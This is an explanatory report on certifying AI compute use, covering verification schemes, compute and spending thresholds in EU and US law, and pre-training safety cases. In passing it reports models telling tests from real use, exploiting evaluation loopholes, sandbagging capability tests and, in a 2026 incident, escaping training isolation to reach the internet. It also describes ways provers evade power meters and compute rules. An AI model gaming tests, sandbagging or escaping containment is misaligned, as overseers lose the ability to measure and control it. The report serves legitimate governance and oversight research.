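# Verifying safe use of AI compute by certifying training runs, developers or jurisdictions

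## What a certificate of safe compute use has to show

A certificate of safe compute use is a statement by an inspecting body that a party's AI chips have done only work that agreed safety rules allow. It is needed because, as Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a model for social benefit and a model for criminal misuse train on the same chips and differ at most in code and data. Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty with centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, for bombs.

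### Chips, operations and training runs

AI chips are processors that do very many simple calculations at once. The common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). Their basic calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Compute is the processing that these chips do, and one can count it in FLOP or in chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip running for one hour. (Some authors also use the word for the chips themselves.)

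*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, as 312 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. At that rate, one chip would take about 10,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold above which a US executive order once required developers to report a model. A hundred thousand chips would take a little over five weeks, and longer in practice because real runs fall short of the peak. The A100 reaches 624 trillion operations a second with 8-bit integers, so a count of operations means little without the number format.

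Training sets a model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in a neural network. A training run is a computation that produces or changes weights, from its first step to its final checkpoint, the last saved copy of the weights. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by training it on a narrower dataset or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Inference is using the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

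A certificate that covered only pre-training would leave out a growing part of what makes a model capable. The same report found that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute used when the model is run.

### Why inspectors would look at compute

Ideally an inspector would examine the model itself. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are still too weak to reliably prove anything about those workings to another party. It is easier to establish how much compute was used and how it was divided between training and inference.

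*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. Large runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model. Chips' output is also measurable, and few companies can make them. According to the UN board's brief, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares chips with other things an inspector might count. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up almost no space. Chips are both specialised and bulky, so an inspector can account for them with less intrusion into unrelated business.

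These advantages hold for big, concentrated projects but are weakening for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training spread over several sites, together with distillation (training one model on another's outputs), has made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. Shavit adds that hundreds of thousands of chips went into circulation before anyone thought of monitoring them, and governments may be unable to modify or even find them. No scheme can expect to catch training runs small enough to be done on those chips.

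### The prover and the verifier

The prover is the party that must show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Both terms come from computer security. In domestic oversight, the prover is a company and the verifier is a regulator. Between states, the prover may be a government answering for the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a rival government or an international agency.

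Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes a state that simply throws the inspectors out. Because a covert adversary wants to avoid looking guilty, open refusal to cooperate is evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation already treats non-cooperation as a presumed sign of violation. A covert adversary will also cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so strengthening a check that is already strong adds almost nothing.

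The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that records traffic at the boundary of a data centre. Its two security requirements are that the prover cannot smuggle significant amounts of information past the device and that the verifier cannot use it to extract the prover's trade secrets. A state that fears espionage will reject a scheme that meets only the first requirement.

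### Three claims on one certificate

Suppose a rule permits training runs below a certain size, provided that the training data contain no hazardous biological sequences. An issuer could then certify any of three things:

- This is what ran: these data, this code, this many operations.
- What ran met the rule: the total was under the limit and the data contained no hazardous sequences.
- The rule makes the result safe: a model trained in this way will not help anyone to build a pathogen.

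Compute evidence directly concerns which computations ran. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the data entering and leaving the data centre. The verifier can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which then go to a secure facility. Rerunning the computation there tests whether the prover described it accurately. Cankaya and colleagues treat assessing legality as a further stage outside their design, and they leave the choice of which workloads to allow to regulation.

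How much compute evidence helps to show compliance depends on the rule. For a limit on operations, an accurate record of the run is nearly sufficient. For a rule about dangerous capabilities, the record only identifies the right model to test. That identification is still useful, because a prover could otherwise submit a harmless model in place of the one it trained. Baker and colleagues observe that identifying the models, data and code and then running the tests is much of the work under any rule. But tests can give misleading results even on the right model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

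Compute evidence cannot settle whether the rule makes the result safe, because that depends on how a technical property relates to harm in the world. Baker and colleagues say that even if a model verifiably used fewer than some number of operations, or scored below some mark on a risk test, a separate analysis must establish whether this addresses the original worry. Shavit concedes that extrapolations from compute cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Some routes to harm also need little compute. Sastry and colleagues point to narrow models with dangerous capabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. A thief can also copy the weights produced by a properly certified run.

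*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes the assumption that compute measures how easily a model could become a weapon. That assumption doesn't follow from the fair observation that a shortage of compute holds back the most advanced research. The criticism is sound, and it applies to treating a certificate of compute use as a certificate of safety, but it doesn't undermine evidence of which workloads ran. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes assessment, which evaluates a system and its effects, from verification, which checks claims about it. It lists the verification of compute workloads as a separate open problem.

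### Declared and undeclared use

To prove that its compute use is compliant, a party must show both that the uses it has declared to the verifier comply with the rules and that it has no undeclared uses. A record of one compliant run is not enough, because a developer could be conducting a forbidden run elsewhere. Baker and colleagues adapted these two requirements from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete.

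A declared use can fail because the declaration is false, or because it is true but describes something forbidden. An undeclared use can take place on chips that the verifier knows about or on chips that it does not. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) gives an example on known chips, in which the operator runs its declared inference work alongside a second process that uses the spare capacity to train a model. Every statement in the operator's declaration could be true, but the declaration is incomplete because it omits the training.

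Completeness is the harder of the two to show, because it requires evidence that the chips did no other work. The usual approach is to add up all the work the chips could have done, subtract the work the prover can demonstrate, and see how much capacity is left unaccounted for.

The argument has one gap, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge. A prover might commit a violation in each half that is too small to notice, and the two could combine into a large one. They propose a safety margin, such as setting the size limit within each half at 50% of the limit for the whole. Some rules need only part of the proof. To check a cap on how many chips a state owns, a verifier only has to rule out hidden clusters and can ignore what the known chips are doing. To check that a company serves customers with the model it advertises, a verifier only has to confirm that the company's declarations are accurate.

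### Run, developer, jurisdiction

The unit of certification is what a certificate covers, and the smallest unit is a single training run. In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the prover must later produce a training transcript, the stored record of the run, that accounts for each snapshot. A certificate for one run could state that the run produced a given model from the declared data and code and stayed under the agreed limit. It would not show what the developer's other chips were doing.

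A certificate can instead apply to a developer that carries out many runs. The UN board's brief outlines a licensing system in which developers must register before they can obtain large-scale compute, and cloud companies would check for a licence before renting out their chips. The licence certifies the organisation and its conduct, including in runs it has not yet begun.

The largest unit is the jurisdiction, the state or group of states that supervises developers. Baker and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others to certify states whose oversight of civilian AI meets an international standard. Baker and colleagues caution that, because the proposal focuses on civilian AI, it is not designed to withstand deception by a major state.

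A single system can combine checks on training runs, developers and jurisdictions. The UN board's brief describes a reporting system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the compute provider confirms the notification before granting access. Access could also be limited to certified developers from participating jurisdictions.

### How to judge a scheme

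A scheme's burden is the money, delay and staff time it requires of both sides, and the secrets it exposes. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct while keeping chosen inputs hidden, multiply the computing work of language-model inference by about 500,000. They estimated that storing inference records for later checks would add around 0.01% to the cost of inference. The risk to secrets is harder to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a tension between providing enough evidence of compliance and preserving confidentiality for commercial and security interests. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals almost nothing else, but kilobytes of explanation could be enough to leak an algorithm.

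Discriminating power is how well a check separates compliant from non-compliant use. It is measured by the detection rate, which is the share of violations that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant uses that it flags by mistake. For example, the detection rate of random sampling can be calculated. If a fraction *p* of a prover's records is false and the verifier tests *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one record in a thousand is false, and 3,200 tests have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records.

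Evidentiary strength is how much a passed check should raise a sceptic's confidence that the prover complied, given what the prover could have faked or withheld. If the check has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, a pass multiplies the odds of compliance by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). For a hypothetical check with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a pass multiplies the odds by 19, so a sceptic who began at 50% should end at 95%. If the prover can disguise its work so that the check catches only 20% of violations, the multiplier drops to about 1.2, and the same sceptic should end at 54%. A detection rate from tests on honest or clumsy operators can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how often the check would catch a prover who has studied it.

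Even a perfect, tamper-proof power meter could fail to rule out a large amount of hidden work, because the prover controls how much energy each operation takes. For A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case bound on hidden work of 116% of the machine's full capacity in its declared number format, and a schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under observed conditions, with the tightest restrictions they considered. All these figures assume that the declared work took place, which a meter cannot confirm.

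Unequal treatment is a scheme's tendency to burden some developers or states more than others that pose the same risk. This is also called "discrimination" in everyday English, but it is separate from accuracy. A size limit can sort large runs from small ones without error and still burden a big laboratory while exempting a small one whose narrow model is just as dangerous. Sastry and colleagues still want small-scale compute exempted to protect privacy, so lightening the burden in this way means accepting some unequal treatment. A check with a low average false-alarm rate can also be unequal. If the rate is 2%, nearly all of the false alarms might occur at the few developers whose legitimate work looks unusual, and they would then face most of the investigations.

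## Deciding which runs and developers are covered

Inspectors cannot check every use of AI chips, so the designers of a scheme begin by deciding who has to take part. They do this with a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a model or a company under the rules. A run trigger, also called a model trigger, is an amount of compute used to train one model. A developer trigger is a fact about the company, usually its revenue or its spending. Both are proxies for danger. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can be useful if it covers most of the dangerous cases, leaves out most of the harmless ones and is hard to dodge, even though a model does not become dangerous at exactly that point.

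### The lines in current law

The EU AI Act sets a threshold for training runs at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is at least as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

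A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission treats 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. But a model can exceed this threshold without being general-purpose. For example, a chess program trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP can only play chess.

The presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> can cover a model it shouldn't or miss one it should, and the Act provides a way to correct each error. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence and obey the rules while it waits for a decision. Its safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the leading models.

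The Act covers only models that a developer places on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as running it in a process that is essential to a service for customers. The Act does not cover a model that its developer keeps purely for research, however large the training run.

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching number formats. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", who must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue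 in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, combines the same compute and revenue thresholds. The EU presumption does not depend on company size.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sets out a trigger based only on the developer. Its sample text covers any person or organisation that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly that much of the risk lies in how an organisation behaves rather than in any single model, which is also the main argument for certifying developers.

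### Estimating the size of a run

A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain where the 6 comes from. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per weight. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about four. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for each token, and for these P is the number in use.

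Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of the state threshold. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but this run would not make it subject to the state laws.

The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips actually reached, called utilisation. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about this size. The same number of H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and running at 40% of it, would finish the example run in about 64 days. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%, so someone who knew only the number of chips and the 64 days would put the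 run between 1.8 and 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is still between the two lines.

Neither method is exact. For Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and parameter estimates for 23 models differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> for a run whose true size was 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

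Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and average them, but their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. The choice can decide whether the EU presumption applies. If the two estimates are 0.85 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.995 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just below it.

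### What counts toward the total

The bigger uncertainty is which operations to count. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues use a narrower rule in their study, which they wrote for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, but which isn't Commission policy. They count operations that update the final model's weights and operations that produce training material dependent on the model's current state. The table applies both sets of rules to the example run and some variations on it.

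| Case | Erben and colleagues (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | European Commission (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The example run | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning added, making up 20% of the new total | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 trillion of the tokens are private synthetic data, selected from 20 trillion | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Crashes force the developer to repeat 10% of the work | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| A 40-billion-parameter student learns from the example model's probabilities | 1.56 | 1.56 |
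| The same student learns from private text written by the example model | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| Ten models of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each, joined into a mixture of experts | 1 | 10 |

**Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts a task many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Erben and colleagues count the compute used for the attempts as well as for the adjustments, because attempts made by the current model would be much less useful for training a different one. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP and training on it took about 10<sup>11</sup>, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

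The share is smaller in language models but growing. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. At that share, the example run's total rises to 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The run would reach the state threshold only if reinforcement learning used 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly 1.8 times as much compute as pre-training.

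**Synthetic data** is training material that a model wrote. In the table's example, a separate model with 400 billion parameters writes 20 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Writing takes about two operations per weight per token, so this takes 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Erben and colleagues leave this compute out because other developers could reuse the data, although they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission counts it, including the compute used for discarded samples. But it exempts publicly accessible data, so a developer could apparently reduce its total by publishing the data.

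**Restarted runs.** When a large run crashes, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. Erben and colleagues exclude work that does not lead to the final weights. The Commission's guidelines don't mention crashes, but they exclude failed experiments, which suggests that the lost steps would be excluded too. A hardware estimate would still include those steps, since the chips were busy, and would give about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead of the table's 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Ordinary crashes rarely add this much. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only 1%.

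**Distillation.** Training the 40-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well under the EU threshold. The larger teacher model uses another 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to process or write the same number of tokens. Erben and colleagues count the teacher's compute if the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, but not if the teacher only writes text that anyone could train on. Under the Commission's general rule, the teacher's compute counts in both cases unless the text is public. Neither set of rules counts the compute used to train the teacher. Including it would bring the student's total to 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 14 times the compute used for its own training.

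**Combined models.** For the ten joined models, Erben and colleagues count only the training compute of the largest, arguing that joining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all ten, which gives a total ten times as large.

**Later modification.** If a developer keeps training its own model after release, the extra compute counts toward that model's total. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a fixed threshold for systemic-risk models, a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, for use when the modifier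 doesn't know the original total. A company that exceeds the threshold for a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk duties.

Very few developers who modify a model will use close to a third of its original training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one stage of Meta's own post-training of Llama 3 405B, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. That little compute can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the rule exempts both ordinary businesses that adapt a model and someone who retrains it to ignore its safeguards.

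### The case against compute lines

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini.

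The small version did better than many leading models at coding and mathematics. Such models also improve when given more time to think, and the compute this uses does not count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan also question whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model.

They think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Their evidence is a Microsoft paper that gives its size as about 100 billion parameters, a figure they warn could be wrong. If it is right, and if OpenAI used 15 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is far below the state threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> but only just below the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, and reinforcement learning might well have pushed the model over the EU threshold. So the example is much stronger evidence against a threshold of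 10<sup>26</sup> than against one of 10<sup>25</sup>.

OpenAI, which made o1-mini, also trains large models. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves describe a hybrid rule that would cover this case, because once a developer has trained one model above the compute threshold, the rule applies to all of its risky activities. Small reasoning models are a serious problem for rules that cover only individual models above the threshold. They are less of a problem for rules that use compute to identify developers, unless the developer has never trained a large model.

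Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that someone has to define training compute, and that companies will exploit the definition. States could count it differently, leaving a model covered in one state and exempt in another. Regulators would then have to audit training practices just to learn who was covered, with no gain in safety. The table above supports their concern, since two careful sets of rules written in the same year for the same law differ by a factor of ten on combined models.

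Erben and colleagues concede that every definition encourages designs that comply on paper while defeating its purpose. One of their own rules would do so. To save paperwork, they let a developer leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. A developer at 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> could use this to report about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They also discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, and suggest that it could cut the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. The example run would then count as less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. (They derived the 0.16 from energy use, so it isn't really a count of operations.)

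Some cases may have no good answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that discovers a far more efficient training method, which its developer uses to build a powerful successor below the threshold. A regulator could treat the successor as covered because a covered model helped create it, but would then have to decide how much of the discovery was due to the model and how much to human researchers.

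Finally, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At the lower rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would be a fortieth of the largest run's compute a year later. In 2025, Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

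More efficient training, by contrast, is a reason to lower the compute threshold, because each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. A regulator who wants to watch the leading developers should therefore keep raising the threshold, while one who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability should keep lowering it. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and a law that doesn't state which it intends gives its regulator no basis for updating the threshold.

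### What compute lines still do well

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know how much compute a run will use early enough to tell a regulator before the model exists. They have to reserve chips before a large run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice once the developer has committed the chips, though the timing they suggest varies within the study from a few days to four weeks before training.

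Capability tests come too late to determine which runs and developers are covered, and developers can train or prompt a model to do badly on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous test result brought a company under the rules, the company would have a reason not to look for one. The two sides agree that these tests are unsuitable, which rules out the most obvious alternative to using compute or spending.

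Compute thresholds also tend to exempt small firms, because compute costs money, but how well they do so depends on where the threshold is set. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at about $7 million, which many start-ups could raise. At the same price, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $70 million. By their figures, prices fall by roughly a quarter each year, so a threshold will exempt fewer small firms over time unless the regulator raises it.

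Outsiders can check compute, at least in part, because cloud companies keep their own records of what their customers used. This matters when choosing a trigger, because a dishonest prover can avoid any condition that only it can measure by misreporting the measurement.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge the objection that small models can be dangerous, but answer that the threshold doesn't have to catch them because the Commission can designate them. They are partly right, but designation depends on a regulator noticing the model and usually comes after the model exists, so regulators lose the early warning for small models.

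### Testing the spending line

A spending threshold avoids many of these problems. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and a legislator with no technical training can follow those changes. A company that spends $1 billion a year is covered whether it puts the money into one huge run or a hundred small ones, and nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

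Measuring spending also raises problems of definition. Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure the cost of training, and that it's unclear whether to include salaries and experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid part of this problem by counting all research and development, but accountants would still have some choice in how to count it. Suppose a company buys $3 billion worth of chips. Counting the full price at once would put the company over the threshold in the first year, but spreading the cost evenly over four years would count only $750 million that year and keep it under.

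Companies might also split their research spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to handle this. Banking regulators, for example, check whether companies are under common control, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a sham to be obvious. That seems right for a subsidiary, but it is less clear for a partnership in which a cloud company supplies chips to an independent laboratory in return for shares, since the laboratory may record little spending on the chips.

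An efficient newcomer is harder to cover. If 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs $70 million, a company could do 14 training runs at the state threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> before spending $1 billion on compute. Salaries and failed experiments would add to the total, but a newcomer that copied published methods could keep both low. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The same number of H100s, at 40% utilisation, would take about 143 days to pass the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and nearly four years to pass the state threshold. A compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would cover a developer of this kind, and the other triggers would probably miss it.

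Financial triggers work even less well for state projects. A government laboratory may have no revenue, and its spending may be secret or spread over several ministries. It may also pay less than the market price for electricity and staff. An inspector from a rival state cannot audit a defence budget, but can sometimes see a data centre. Compute is therefore the better basis for coverage in an agreement between states, though spending may be simpler for domestic law.

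### Who is wrongly caught and who is missed

These hypothetical cases show how the triggers differ in practice. The California column refers to the full duties of a large frontier developer.

| Case | EU: over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | California: over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue | Over $1 billion research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory's small reasoning model, 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Missed unless designated | Developer covered because of its larger models | Developer covered |
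| A newcomer's first model, 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with $150 million spent and no revenue | Covered | Missed, though lighter duties apply | Missed |
| A state laboratory's secret model, 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Missed if never on the EU market | Missed for lack of revenue | Missed unless someone can prove the spending |
| A start-up's model well behind the frontier, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Covered, but may contest | Not covered | Not covered |
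| A large company spending $1.5 billion on general AI research, with no run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

If the start-up's model is harmless, the EU line wrongly covers it and imposes costs on a firm that can least afford them. The spending line may wrongly cover the large company, which can afford the paperwork but may pose little risk. The newcomer is the clearest case of unequal treatment, because two of the three triggers exempt it from the main duties for having little money, even though its model is as large as an established laboratory's.

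A law that combines two triggers makes different errors depending on whether it requires both or either. Suppose each trigger catches 80% of dangerous developers and 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both triggers catches 64% of dangerous developers and 4% of harmless ones, while requiring either catches 96% of dangerous developers and 36% of harmless ones. Real errors overlap, because large runs cost a lot of money, so the actual differences would be smaller. Still, California requires both triggers for its full duties, and so has chosen to burden few harmless companies even though it will miss more dangerous ones.

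A scheme that must withstand deliberate evasion should define coverage broadly. It could cover any developer that exceeds either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, apply the rules to all of that developer's work, and use revenue only to decide how much paperwork to require. The regulator would also need the power to designate developers below both thresholds as covered.

Even this would fail if dangerous capabilities became cheap enough for very many groups to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier in that case. They suggest investing heavily in defences, such as making critical infrastructure more resilient, because strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between states.

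## Certifying a single training run

Suppose the law requires a certificate for the example run from the previous section, which uses 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and takes about 64 days on 16,384 H100 chips. Regulators today would have no independent way to check the certificate's figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU's rules, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary arrangement all rely on developers' own reports. The procedure below therefore draws on research designs, some of them unbuilt, and on rules that one developer wrote for itself.

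### Approval before the run

Inspecting a model only after training can be too late, because some harm can happen during the run. On 20 September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model OpenAI was training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to get round its isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

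The developer would first register the run, giving the planned number of operations, the chips and their location, the data and the training method. Rules can combine several of these details, so a single compute total is not enough. Shavit gives the example of a rule that applies only if a model has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code, and then forbids training it past a set benchmark score. To apply such a rule, the certifier needs to know the planned compute for each stage. Shavit also suggests attaching conditions to approval, such as better protection against theft or more access for auditors.

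The developer also has to argue that the run is safe enough to begin. In aviation and nuclear power, such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

Safety cases fit training runs awkwardly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, but before a training run there is no system to deploy. Unlike an aircraft maker, who can cite tests on the aircraft itself, a developer has only tests on earlier models and early checkpoints, so its case has to rest mostly on how well it can contain the model, monitor it and stop the run.

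### A developer's own version

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

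The documentation covers the training, the containment of the model and the monitoring of what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. Developers should find and repair training tasks that a model can win by cheating. They should track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since training could otherwise teach the model to keep signs of misconduct out of it. Developers should also use checkpoints from the run to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models work.

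The approval procedure is the part a regulator could most easily copy. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team member who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause every run that relies on the case. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

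These rules can delay training runs and releases, and they require extra compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covered. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced and acknowledged that the stricter requirements slow its releases.

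OpenAI's own employees write the safety case, criticise it and hold the vetoes, though outsiders have since gained a limited role. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will test claims that belong in a safety case, including the claim that training did not reward the model for subverting its safeguards. Apollo will see selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This falls short, as thezvi objects, of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. A regulator that adopted the procedure could improve it by giving one of the vetoes to someone outside the company.

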